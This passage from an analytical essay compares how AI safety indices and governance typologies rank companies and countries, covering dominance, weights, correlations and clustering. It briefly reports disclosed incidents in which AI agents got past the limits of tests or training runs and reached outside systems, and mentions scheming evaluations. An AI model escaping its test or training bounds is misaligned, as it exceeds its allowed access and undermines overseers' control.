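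Current Harms plays a part in all five incomparable pairs, and without it only Alibaba Cloud and xAI would remain incomparable. The Future of Life Institute says this domain covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Meta scores badly in it partly because of its record on children's safety, for which a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding. A reader who trusts outcomes more than procedures could therefore reasonably rank Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta, even though those two companies failed Risk Assessment.

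With equal domain weights, by contrast, the companies rank in the same order whatever numbers the letters stand for, as long as better grades get higher numbers. Sorted from best to worst, Meta's grades are C−, D+, D+, D+, D− and F, and Alibaba Cloud's are C−, D, D−, D−, F and F. Meta's grade is at least as good at every position and better at four, so its average must be higher. Sorting the grades settles the other open pairs too. Anyone who accepts the letters but disputes the order of these companies therefore has to dispute the equal weights.

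### What rounding hides

Z.ai's published total is 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud's, although none of its letter grades is better. This is possible because the institute averages the domain scores behind the letters. Z.ai's six letters are worth 3.4 points in all, but its total of 0.88 implies domain scores that add up to about 5.3, a difference of about 1.9. Alibaba Cloud's letters are worth 4.1 points and its domain scores add up to about 5.2, a difference of only 1.1. Z.ai must therefore have the higher score in at least one domain where the two have the same letter. Alibaba Cloud has the higher score wherever its letter is better, so the two are incomparable on the underlying scores.

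The same is true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the institute says that OpenAI leads that domain and Anthropic leads the other five. If the institute rounded scores down to letter grades, as the totals suggest, OpenAI leads by less than 0.4 points. OpenAI would then come first only if Risk Assessment had more than half of the total weight.

This problem doesn't affect the 18 pairs that match one of the top three companies with one of the lower six, because their letter grades differ in every domain. The other 13 ordered pairs have the same grade in at least one domain, so the order of some of them could depend on the weights once the underlying scores are compared.

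### Why other ratings leave more pairs open

The grades already include some weighting, since each reviewer decided how much the indicators in a domain should count. A company that scores higher than another in every domain can still do worse on a single indicator. OpenAI beats xAI in all six domains, but xAI has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and OpenAI has published none. Splitting domains into their indicators can therefore remove dominance, but it can't create it.

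SaferAI's scores order far fewer pairs, with dominance on its four dimensions ordering only 33 of the 66 pairs among twelve companies. The choice of companies doesn't fully explain the difference. Among the five companies in both ratings (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the institute's letters order all ten pairs and SaferAI's scores order five. Percentages show small differences that a shared letter would hide, and these can keep one company from dominating another. A halo effect among the institute's reviewers would also make dominance more common in its grades.

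Dominance is also strict, because it ignores the size of a gap. In Oxford Insights' readiness index, Singapore scores about 40 points more than Rwanda on infrastructure and 39 more on public sector adoption. Rwanda scores half a point more on governance, which makes the two countries incomparable. Half a point could easily be noise, and *Partial Order as Decision Support* acknowledges that the field has no established statistical test for such cases.

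Anyone who accepts the AI Safety Index's domain grades will find that no choice of weights moves any of the lower six companies into the top three. Critics who say the ranking depends on arbitrary weights have a stronger case about fourth to eighth place, where the weights affect the order. That range now includes Meta and xAI, whose rise to fourth and fall to seventh, respectively, made the news in July 2026.

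### Ranges of ranks

A rater who doesn't want to fix the weights can report each company's best and worst rank across all the weights the rater considers admissible. Here the admissible weights are first any positive ones, and then only those that give each domain between 10% and 30%. When the letter grades are converted to grade points, the top three companies and Mistral keep the same ranks under all these weights.

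| Company | Rank with equal weights | Range with any positive weights | Range with weights of 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 5 to 7 | 6 to 7 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

*Combining Different Stakeholders' Opinions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analyses Applying Partial Order Methodology* notes that intervals like these reduce the number of incomparable pairs. Here they reduce it from five to three, all three of which involve xAI. People who can't agree on exact weights might well agree that each domain should count for between 10% and 30%.

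But someone still has to choose the intervals, and the result can depend on them. Ranges can also suggest uncertainty where there is none. The ranges for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overlap, although no set of positive weights puts Z.ai ahead on the letter grades. A range also doesn't show whether a rank is typical or occurs only with extreme weights.

Brüggemann and Patil describe a way to get a full ranking from a partial order without weights. Their method lists every complete ranking that agrees with the settled pairs and averages each case's position across those rankings. Fattore (2018) proposes ranking countries on sustainability with the same kind of average. With many cases, there can be too many possible rankings to calculate, but the 31 settled pairs here leave only nine of the 362,880 possible rankings of the nine companies.

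Alibaba Cloud's average rank across those nine rankings is 4.6 and Meta's is 4.8, which reverses their order under equal weights. The method replaces a debatable choice of weights with an assumption that readers will find harder to notice, which is that every possible ranking counts equally, however extreme the weights that produce it. It also ignores how far apart the grades are.

### Benefit-of-the-doubt weights

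The benefit-of-the-doubt method finds each company's most favourable weights by maximizing

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where no weight is negative and no company in the sample would score above 1 with the same weights.

In the July 2026 letter grades, Anthropic has the best or joint-best grade in every domain. Under this method, another company's score is therefore its grade divided by Anthropic's in the domain where that ratio is highest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind match Anthropic when all the weight is on Risk Assessment, so all three score 1. Meta scores 0.63 with all the weight on Safety Frameworks, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score the same with all the weight on Current Harms.

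The method has thus produced two three-way ties and lost information that dominance had provided. Anthropic has a better letter grade than Google DeepMind in five domains and the same one in the sixth, but the method ties them. Google DeepMind's perfect score also leaves out its D for Existential Safety. Requiring a minimum weight for every domain would break the ties, but it would bring back the argument about weights. The method is more useful for answering a company's complaint of unfair treatment than for ranking the companies.

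### Minimum thresholds

A rater can avoid choosing weights by setting a minimum for each dimension and reporting which cases meet all of them. A high score in one dimension then can't make up for failing another. The reviewers' conclusions in the AI Safety Index lend some support to this approach, since they call for "a floor of practice" that would hold under competitive pressure.

Requiring at least a D in every domain would pass only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Raising the minimum to D+ would exclude Google DeepMind, and raising it to C would exclude every company. A minimum of C would also have failed every company in the previous edition, because the Future of Life Institute gave none of them more than a D for Existential Safety. The result of a uniform minimum therefore depends on a single domain here, and a minimum of C would not help a buyer choose between companies.

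Thresholds work better when users set them for their own purposes. A buyer worried about harm to the public might require at least a C− for Current Harms, which rules out Meta and keeps Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A regulator who requires at least some credit for Risk Assessment would keep Meta and rule out the other two. Both can act on the grades without deciding which of these companies is better overall.

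The drawback of setting a minimum is that it separates scores just above and just below it but ignores even large differences between scores on the same side. Z.ai's F for Governance & Accountability could reflect a score just below the D− that Alibaba Cloud received. A minimum of D− in that domain would separate these two companies, while Alibaba Cloud would pass along with Anthropic, which received a B.

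## Which dimensions are distinct?

Profiles, thresholds and dominance all need a list of dimensions, and the list affects the result. Splitting one dimension in two can make a ranked pair incomparable, and listing the same thing twice doubles its influence on an average. Raters therefore need a way to tell whether two dimensions are distinct.

### Three tests

Two dimensions differ in meaning if a rater can define each without referring to the other. Testing and disclosure meet this test, because a company can test its models without telling anyone. "Quality of testing" and "strength of risk assessment" probably don't, since most raters would score them on the same evidence.

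A difference in meaning may never matter in practice, so a rater should also look for mixed cases, which are high on one dimension and low on the other. The invented companies Alder (9 for testing, 3 for disclosure) and Birch (4 and 7) are mixed in opposite directions. If mixed cases occur in only one direction, one dimension may be a precondition for the other. For example, a company has to run tests before it can publish the results, but it doesn't have to publish them.

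The remaining test is whether the two dimensions are moderately correlated. If the correlation is close to 1, each dimension predicts the other and scoring both adds little. A correlation near zero is compatible with distinctness but makes it harder to argue that both dimensions belong to one broader concept, such as safety. This is the weakest test because the result depends on the sample.

### Correlations in the July 2026 grades

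The correlation between two domains of the AI Safety Index is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are a company's grade points in the two domains and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the nine companies. For Risk Assessment and Governance & Accountability, this gives 8.50/9.45, or 0.90. For Risk Assessment and Current Harms, it gives 4.95/8.25, or 0.60. The table shows all 15 pairs, calculated from the letters that the Future of Life Institute published.

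| | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Current Harms | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Safety Frameworks | | | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Existential Safety | | | | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Governance & Accountability | | | | | 0.95 |

Current Harms is the most distinct of the six domains, while the other five correlate with one another at 0.85 or more. The spacing of the grade-point scale has little effect on this pattern. Using the companies' ranks in each domain instead of grade points changes a correlation of 0.90 to 0.87 and one of 0.60 to 0.64.

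The result depends heavily on Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each have a C− for Current Harms and an F for Risk Assessment. Without them, the correlation between those domains rises from 0.60 to 0.88. If their Fs had been rounded from scores of 0.6, the correlation across all nine companies would be 0.74.

### Why factor analysis says little about nine companies

Researchers often use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds a single component that accounts for 88% of the variance in the six domain grades. An analyst could conclude that AI safety is a single dimension that one score can capture.

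Data on nine companies can't support that conclusion. The index's 37 indicators form 666 pairs, but data on nine companies can contain at most eight independent patterns, however many dimensions there really are. Even a single correlation is very imprecise. The nine aren't a random sample from a large population, since few companies build models at this level, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.60 would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. Later editions would add less information than the same number of independent samples, because they would mostly grade the same companies again.

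Much of the common pattern comes from the gap between the three leaders and the other six companies. Among those six, Risk Assessment still correlates with Governance & Accountability at 0.68, but its correlation with Current Harms is −0.33. The grades therefore separate the two groups well but are much weaker evidence of how the dimensions relate within either group.

### Why the grades move together

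One explanation for the high correlations is a real common factor. A company whose managers care about safety may hire more safety staff, who then run tests, write a framework and answer surveys. Money alone explains the correlations less convincingly, since Meta and xAI can afford safety teams but rank well behind the leaders.

Another explanation is that grades in most domains depend on what companies disclose. An F in Risk Assessment means "no credible assessment" on the Future of Life Institute's grading scale. The institute's staff found no published evaluations of biological or chemical risk for the flagship models of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. This lack of disclosure also lowers these companies' grades in Information Sharing and probably in governance.

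Current Harms relies less on companies' cooperation, because outsiders can run benchmarks and journalists and courts can uncover incidents. It also correlates least with the other domains, as one would expect if disclosure raised the correlations among those domains. But this evidence is weak, because it rests mostly on Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Chinese law could also explain their grades.

Reviewers' overall impressions of a company (the halo effect) could also raise the correlations. The correlations between SaferAI's four dimensions vary more. Its scores for identifying and analysing risks correlate at 0.91, but its scores for analysing and governing them correlate at 0.37. A different researcher scored governance, which may have limited any halo effect. However, SaferAI's sample also included companies such as G42 and Microsoft, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviewers.

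The institute could get better evidence by assigning each domain to a separate panel, so that a reviewer's impression of a company in one domain couldn't affect its grades in the others. If the correlations fall once new disclosure laws require companies to publish their assessments, selective disclosure was probably part of the cause. For now, disclosure is the explanation with the clearest basis in the method, but the published letter grades aren't enough to determine how much of the pattern it explains.

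### Commitment, practice and outcome

The Future of Life Institute uses separate domains for what companies promise, what they do and what happens. Safety Frameworks covers published policies, Risk Assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and Current Harms covers demonstrated outcomes.

Commitment and practice correlate at 0.95 in the letters, partly because companies with frameworks tend to organize and report their tests around those frameworks. But one can change without the other. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, while reviewers continued to praise its tests of whether models scheme or automate AI research. xAI's framework includes danger thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

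Good practice doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. According to reports that the institute collected, OpenAI employees flagged a Canadian user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and the user killed eight people eight months later. A rater who scored only detection would have missed the failure to tell the police.

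A comparison of outcomes needs at least two dimensions. xAI had the third-best average of eight companies on a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, yet it failed Current Harms, where reviewers cited real incidents. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. Z.ai's model came first of eight on AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, but sixth on HELM Safety, a set of tests covering dangers such as violence and fraud.

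### Transparency and safety

Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about a company, and safety concerns how likely its systems are to cause harm. Some safety practices are deliberately secret. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards against biological misuse, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Publishing a working method could help attackers before the company fixes the flaw.

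A disclosure can also make a safer company look worse. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed affected organizations. This episode would lower its score on a measure that counts incidents and raise it on one that counts disclosures. If a rater combines the two measures without saying so, readers can't tell which mattered more.

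Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, raises a similar conflict. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the weights of frontier models without safeguards that resist tampering. The Future of Life Institute counts this against them in its indicator on protecting safeguards. In its privacy indicator, the institute also considers whether people can run a powerful model on their own computers, which released weights allow. Releasing weights can therefore count against a company on one indicator and for it on another in the same domain.

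Transparency and safety mean different things, and some cases are high on one and low on the other. But the correlation of 0.94 between Information Sharing and Risk Assessment can't show that open companies are safer, because raters mostly see what companies disclose.

### Present harms and extreme risks

A harm can be both present and extreme, since "present" refers to time and "extreme" to size. An attack today that killed thousands would be both, yet people often treat present harms and extreme risks as two ends of one scale. Companies also set different thresholds for extreme harm. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

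The Future of Life Institute's domains also overlap here. One benchmark in its Current Harms domain tests whether models refuse expert virology questions with dangerous uses, which has more to do with preventing a future catastrophe than with harm that has already occurred.

The letter grades do include mixed cases in both directions. Meta does better on Risk Assessment (D+) than on Current Harms (D−). It published detailed tests of its Muse Spark model, which it rated "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before adding safeguards, but reviewers criticized its record on children's safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do better on Current Harms but fail both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Keeping the two subjects separate makes sense as long as a rater defines one by harm that has occurred and the other by the size of harm that could occur.

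### Voluntary and legally required conduct

Two companies can behave identically, one by choice and the other because the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a map of the relevant rules for each domain, but did not tell them how to adjust the grades for those rules.

| Source of rules | Examples in the institute's map |
|---|---|
| China | Binding duties to protect user data and label AI-generated content; no binding national rules on assessing frontier risks |
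| European Union | A code of practice that companies sign voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, including tests for severe risks |
| US states | Laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |

The Chinese part of the map resembles the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are better where binding rules exist than where they don't. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Its watermarking evidence for all three is a summary of the national labelling standard and a note that the government enforces it. The companies therefore get credit for being subject to a rule, without a separate check of each company's products.

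The law can't explain everything, because DeepSeek faces the same national rules and got only a D− for Current Harms. There is also no sharp line between voluntary and required conduct. China has a recommended security standard for generative AI that carries no penalties of its own. But regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with binding rules, so most companies would be unwise to treat it as optional.

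Raters could record both whether a company follows each practice and whether the law requires it. That would separate compliance, voluntary effort, breach and lawful inaction. A buyer who wants watermarked images may not care why a company adds the watermarks, but someone predicting what the company would do in a country without such a law should give more weight to voluntary effort.

### Can incidents validate the ratings?

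Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents got past the limits of tests or training runs and reached outside systems. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so these incidents could not have influenced its grades. They therefore look like a test of whether the grades predict anything, and the two companies with the highest grades seem to do badly on it.

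The number of disclosed incidents depends on more than how safe a company is:

disclosed incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose Alder runs its agents for a million hours, has four incidents, and detects and discloses three quarters of them, so it reports three. Birch runs its agents for 100,000 hours and has two incidents, a rate of 20 per million hours. If Birch detects and discloses a tenth of its incidents, its expected number of reports is 0.2. Alder would be expected to report 15 times as many incidents as Birch, although its incident rate is one fifth of Birch's.

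Real companies differ in the same ways. Those with the most capable models can give agents harder tasks. Testing for dangerous abilities creates opportunities for accidents that a company without such tests doesn't have. Companies that monitor their agents closely also discover more incidents. A company with no reported incidents may be safe, inactive or unaware of what its agents are doing.

A fair test of an index's ranking against incidents would need a measure of exposure such as agent hours, a single definition of an incident, and reports from victims or investigators as well as developers. Until those are available, the incidents are more useful for checking what an index covers than how it ranks companies. The institute's indicator for dangerous capability tests focuses on public releases because companies disclose too little about their internal use of models. Its reviewers had already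 called the risks of internal use under-examined, and incidents during testing and training suggest that this gap in coverage matters.

### Three proposals for national dimensions

Governments pose a similar problem, but researchers can read most of their rules. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, proposes five dimensions, each with two poles:

- centralized or decentralized authority
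- robust or minimal monitoring and enforcement
- adaptive or enduring rules
- private leadership or control shared with the public
- a broad or targeted range of social concerns

Each choice has drawbacks. Central authorities can coordinate more easily, for example, while decentralized ones may respond better to local needs and be harder for an industry to capture. Schiff warns that a country's position on one dimension makes some positions on the others more likely.

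Two of the five dimensions are hard to use as single scales. The EU's AI Act is both enduring and adaptive, because it is difficult to amend but lets officials update its lists of high-risk uses. The scale from private leadership to shared control has no obvious place for China, where the state leads.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a taxonomy for binding AI rules, based partly on interviews with regulators and independent experts. Its eleven metrics are:

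- the law's status, novelty and reach, and the maturity of the country's digital law
- enforcement, sanctions and operationalization (standards, audits and technical expertise)
- international cooperation and stakeholder consultation
- whether rules apply before release or after harm, and whether they target technologies or uses

The taxonomy includes only items that researchers can measure without much discretion, which should make it more reliable than broad judgements. But some metrics overlap. For example, it lists third-party audits under enforcement and internal and external audits under operationalization, so one audit requirement can count twice. The taxonomy covered the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, but the American order it used is no longer in force and the Canadian bill has stalled.

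*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), compares governments on three levels. The first is how they rank six policy objectives, such as preventing harm, protecting rights and promoting innovation. The second is how they use two levers, which are direct state control and influence over how concentrated private power is. The third is whether they want common international rules, and with whom. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, were among those that gave the project support or input.

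CERRE's two levers do not clearly pass the tests of distinctness. State control combines a government's willingness to control AI with its ability to do so. CERRE acknowledges that a government may have one without the other, but places both unwilling and incapable governments at the weak end because they leave companies with similar freedom. This grouping works as a description of the present but is less helpful for predicting change, since a merely unwilling government can change its mind much faster than an incapable one can build up its powers.

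The definitions of the levers also overlap. CERRE classifies private power in China as dispersed, even though the country has large AI companies, because those companies are subordinate to the state. Strong state control therefore helps determine the score for private power. Measuring market concentration instead would avoid this overlap, but it would describe the industry rather than how a country governs it.

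### A shorter list

Six dimensions cover most of what these proposals say about the structure of a governance regime. The pairs below describe the situation in October 2026.

| Dimension | Question | Contrasting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | Does the country have a general AI law? | The EU has the AI Act. The United Kingdom relies on guidance and existing laws. |
| Scope | Does one law cover many uses, or do separate rules cover particular technologies? | The EU has one broad law. China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and human-like chatbots. |
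| Timing | Do the main rules apply before release or after harm? | China requires security assessments before public release. US federal authorities rely mostly on consumer protection and other existing laws afterwards. |
| Enforcement | What happens to companies that break AI rules? | China can impose fines of up to 5% of turnover and suspend services. Canada has no general AI law with penalties of its own. |
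| Centralization | Does one authority lead? | China's internet regulator leads on AI rules. The United States divides the work among federal agencies and states. |
| State capacity | Can the government make leading developers comply? | Most leading developers are within reach of US authorities. Singapore mostly faces foreign companies. |

The list leaves out adaptiveness because most laws combine fixed and flexible parts. It also leaves out consultation and international cooperation, which describe how a government makes rules more than what the rules do. It includes a law's status under bindingness, and sanctions and audits under enforcement.

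The table doesn't provide enough evidence that some pairs of dimensions in the list are distinct. Canada's lack of AI penalties doesn't show that enforcement differs from bindingness, because a country without an AI law has nothing to enforce. China's local AI regulations are better evidence, because they are legally binding but, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies that ignore them mainly risk losing benefits such as subsidies and tax breaks.

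A government's capacity to act on AI is also distinct from how binding its AI laws are. The United States has no general federal AI law, yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended within days of its release. Conversely, an enacted law may not yet bind anyone. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

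Brazil may show that scope and centralization are separate dimensions. The taxonomy in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies Brazil's AI bill as horizontal, like the EU's law, because it covers many sectors. Schiff groups Brazil with the United States and the United Kingdom as decentralized. Both classifications can be right, since one broad law can leave enforcement to many agencies. The bill was still before Brazil's lower house when the taxonomy appeared, so it is weaker evidence than an established regime.

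A country's score can also depend on which level of government the rater examines. US federal policy is mostly reactive, but California requires large developers to publish risk summaries before or when they release a new frontier model. The federal government has challenged such state laws. A single US score on timing would hide that dispute, so federal and state rules need separate entries.

These six dimensions describe how governments regulate, but not why. The EU and China both have binding rules, checks before release, heavy penalties and strong central authorities, so they would look alike on four of the six. But CERRE finds that fundamental rights are largely absent from China's AI policy, while *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes Chinese rules as focused on national security and control of online information. A company planning a product launch might not need that distinction,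 but anyone comparing how well the two systems protect citizens would need purpose as a seventh dimension.

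## How are regimes sorted into types?

A country's scores on several dimensions can be treated as coordinates that locate it in a space. The sociologist Lazarsfeld, in *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research*, called this an attribute space, and his colleague Barton later renamed it a property space. A typology divides the space into regions. Lazarsfeld argued that any set of types can be described this way, even one reached by intuition, because others can work out afterwards which dimensions and divisions would produce it.

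### Listing the cells and reducing them

The researcher starts by listing every combination of values on the dimensions as a cell. Six dimensions with two values each, such as bindingness, scope, timing, enforcement, centralization and state capacity, give 2⁶ = 64 cells. Bennett and Elman (2006) think researchers can manage about five or six two-valued variables at most. The AGILE Index covers only 40 countries, so at least 24 of the 64 cells would be empty.

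The next step is to merge or drop cells. *Explanatory Typologies in Qualitative Studies of International Politics* (Elman, 2005) distinguishes five ways to do this.

| Method | What the researcher does | Example for AI regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Gives a dimension fewer values | Treats small and large fines alike |
| Indexing | Merges cells with the same total score | Adds a point for binding rules and a point for a lead authority |
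| Logical compression | Drops impossible combinations | Drops fines for breaking voluntary rules |
| Empirical compression | Drops cells that contain no cases | Drops a combination that no country has |
| Pragmatic compression | Merges cells whose differences don't matter for the purpose | Ignores who enforces the rules when advising on launch dates |

Logical compression removes 16 of the 64 cells because they combine voluntary rules with penalties for breaking them. Pragmatic compression can remove many more. A developer that wants to know whether the law requires checks before a launch needs only three types: binding rules that apply before release, binding rules that apply afterwards, and no binding rules. Empirical compression is riskier because a country may later adopt a combination that was deleted because no country had used it. Elman therefore also discusses how to rediscover deleted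 cells.

Typologies and composite indices are closely related. Lazarsfeld treats the weighted index as one way of reducing the space. In his example from housing research, a home with central heating and a refrigerator but no plumbing may get the same score as a home with only plumbing. The index then puts both homes in one class, although they have no amenity in common.

Lazarsfeld also worked backwards from existing types to the dimensions underlying them, a procedure he called substruction. The psychologist Erich Fromm had proposed four types of authority in families: complete authority, simple authority, lack of authority and rebellion. Lazarsfeld crossed three levels of parental authority with three degrees of acceptance by the children and found that Fromm's types covered seven of the nine combinations. One of the two missing from Fromm's list was weak authority with willing acceptance,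 which suggested that some children might long for an authority that nobody offered them.

### What makes a typology sound

According to Collier and colleagues, a typology should have one overarching concept, and each type should be a kind of that concept. For example, the concept could be "ways of governing AI", and each type would be one such way. The researcher should state the dimensions on which the types differ and use the same ones to define every type. The political scientist Gabriel Almond broke this rule in 1956 when he sorted political systems into Anglo-American, continental European, preindustrial and totalitarian. These types mix geography, economic development and methods of rule, so a country could belong to two of them.

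If the types are supposed to be classes, every case should fit exactly one. Albert Hirschman's three responses to a declining organization (exit, voice and loyalty) fail this test, because a member can protest and then either leave or stay. Collier and colleagues fix the scheme by asking separately whether members leave and whether they speak up.

A typology must also keep description apart from explanation. Bennett and Elman say that a descriptive typology defines the types, a classificatory one assigns cases to them, and an explanatory one predicts what happens under each combination of causes. Sorting countries by how binding their rules are and how they are enforced describes their regimes, but the claim that binding rules with central enforcement lead to fewer accidents is a prediction and needs separate evidence on accidents.

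### A two-by-two example

The table sorts four countries by whether their main AI rules are binding and whether one authority leads enforcement. For voluntary rules, enforcement here means promoting them and using existing laws against companies that cause harm.

| | One authority leads | Several authorities share the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | China | Ireland |
| **Voluntary rules** | Singapore | United Kingdom |

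China's internet regulator takes the lead on the country's AI rules. Ireland applies the EU's AI Act through several existing regulators, although the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks from its digital development agency. The United Kingdom leaves existing regulators to apply guidance and general laws in their own fields.

An index that gives one point for binding rules and one for a lead authority scores China 2, Ireland and Singapore 1 each, and the United Kingdom 0. Ireland and Singapore tie even though they differ on both dimensions. Unequal weights would break the tie, but the index would still present a difference in kind as one of amount.

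The United States is hard to place in a single cell. It has no general federal AI law, which would put it in the same cell as the United Kingdom, but several states have binding laws for large developers, which would put it in Ireland's. A researcher could classify the federal government and the states separately, but the country would then have no single type. Adding a third value for partly binding rules would raise the number of cells from four to six, and the researcher would have to define the new row.

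A third option is to invent a "fragmented" type just for the United States. Elman warns against relabelling anomalies in this way, since a new name can hide a misfit without explaining it. Peter Hall and David Soskice had a similar problem with their typology of European economies, because some countries fitted neither main type. They wrote only that these were "sometimes described as Mediterranean", and Collier and colleagues praise them for being open about the problem.

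### Ideal types

The sociologist Max Weber used "ideal types", which no real case has to match. *Ideal types, values, and selectivity* (2010) quotes his explanation that a researcher forms an ideal type by exaggerating one or more points of view and combining many scattered phenomena into a consistent picture. His example is the medieval "city economy". He wrote that an ideal type in its pure form "cannot be found empirically anywhere in reality."

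An ideal type of state-directed AI governance might have one agency that approves every model, sets its purpose and supervises its use. China resembles this type in some ways, but its companies still develop many products on their own initiative. An ideal type is meant to make such departures visible, so they don't refute it. If the type were instead a class defined by the approval of every model, the same departures would exclude China from it.

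Ideal types suit mixed cases, since a researcher can describe the United States as close to one type in Washington and another in California. But they are harder to prove wrong, because every country may depart from every type. The researcher therefore needs to say in advance how large a departure would make the types useless.

### Three ways to assign cases

**Explicit rules** are the simplest way to sort regimes. For the table above, a rule might class a country as binding if it has a law in force that places AI-specific duties on private developers. Another researcher could apply this rule to the same laws and check the result. Researchers could still disagree about a law whose main duties Parliament has postponed, so the rule should specify which date counts.

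**Cluster analysis** groups cases with similar scores. It starts from a measure of the distance between two profiles, usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of Cronbach and Gleser's sum of squared differences. One common procedure, average linkage, starts with each case as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average. For example, it can be applied to eight countries from Oxford Insights' readiness index: the United States, Singapore, China, Denmark, Ireland, Jordan, Nigeria and Rwanda. Their scores for governance, infrastructure, development and diffusion, and public sector adoption describe readiness more than regimes, but the method is the same. Denmark and Ireland merge first, at a distance of 12.5, followed by Nigeria and Rwanda at 12.9.

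The researcher then has to decide where to stop. A silhouette score helps by comparing each country's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means a country fits its group well, and a negative value means the country is closer to another group. The average is 0.42 with two groups, 0.32 with three and 0.30 with four, so two is the best choice by this test. But those two groups only separate the five countries ranked between 1st and 17th overall from the three ranked between 63rd and 74th.

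Clustering by pattern gives a different result. Subtracting each country's average from its scores changes Ireland's nearest neighbour from Denmark to Nigeria, because Ireland and Nigeria both score much higher on governance than on infrastructure or development. Both results are valid, since the first mostly compares the level of the scores and the second compares their pattern, but a researcher has to choose between them before clustering.

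Stopping at three groups shows how unstable clusters can be.

| Scores used | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pillars | United States, Singapore, Denmark, Ireland | China | Jordan, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Without public sector adoption | China, Singapore, Denmark, Ireland | United States | Jordan, Nigeria, Rwanda |

China is alone in the first row mainly because of its score of 49.0 for public sector adoption, which Oxford Insights suspects is too low. If that score were 50.0 and nothing else changed, China would join Singapore, Denmark and Ireland, and the United States would be alone. A type that depends on one doubtful point is weak support for an argument. Researchers can look for such problems by repeating the analysis with slightly different data, another distance measure or another merging rule.

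**Fuzzy sets** let a case belong to a type by degrees, from 0 for fully outside to 1 for fully inside. The researcher usually fixes three anchors for each dimension: full membership, full non-membership and a crossover point of 0.5. A case's membership in a combination of sets is its lowest membership in any of them, and its membership in the opposite of a set is one minus its membership in that set.

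Suppose a researcher gives the United States 0.4 for binding rules and 0.2 for central enforcement. Its memberships in the four cells are then:

- binding and central: min(0.4, 0.2) = 0.2
- binding and dispersed: min(0.4, 0.8) = 0.4
- voluntary and central: min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2
- voluntary and dispersed: min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6

The country belongs mostly with the United Kingdom but partly with Ireland. If new state laws raised its score for binding rules to 0.55, its two largest memberships would be 0.55 in the binding, dispersed type and 0.45 in the voluntary, dispersed type. Under a strict classification the country would change type, while its fuzzy scores would shift only modestly. The drawback of fuzzy scores is that readers get four numbers per country instead of one label and need to trust the anchors.

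### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Two researchers may use different names or numbers of types, so counting matching labels won't show whether they agree. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985, looks at pairs of cases instead. Let

- S be the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings,
- A and B be the number of pairs that share a group in the first and in the second,
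- N be the number of all pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n cases.

If the group sizes stayed the same and chance alone decided the members, the expected value of S would be E = AB/N. The index is

ARI = (S − E) / [(A + B)/2 − E]

It equals 1 when the groupings are identical, averages 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce, and can be negative.

In each of the two rows of the table above, nine of the 28 pairs of countries share a group. Six pairs do so in both rows. E is therefore 81/28, or 2.9, and the index is (6 − 2.9)/(9 − 2.9) = 0.51. Counting the pairs on which the groupings agree gives a higher figure, 22 out of 28 or 79%, partly because most pairs are in different groups anyway.

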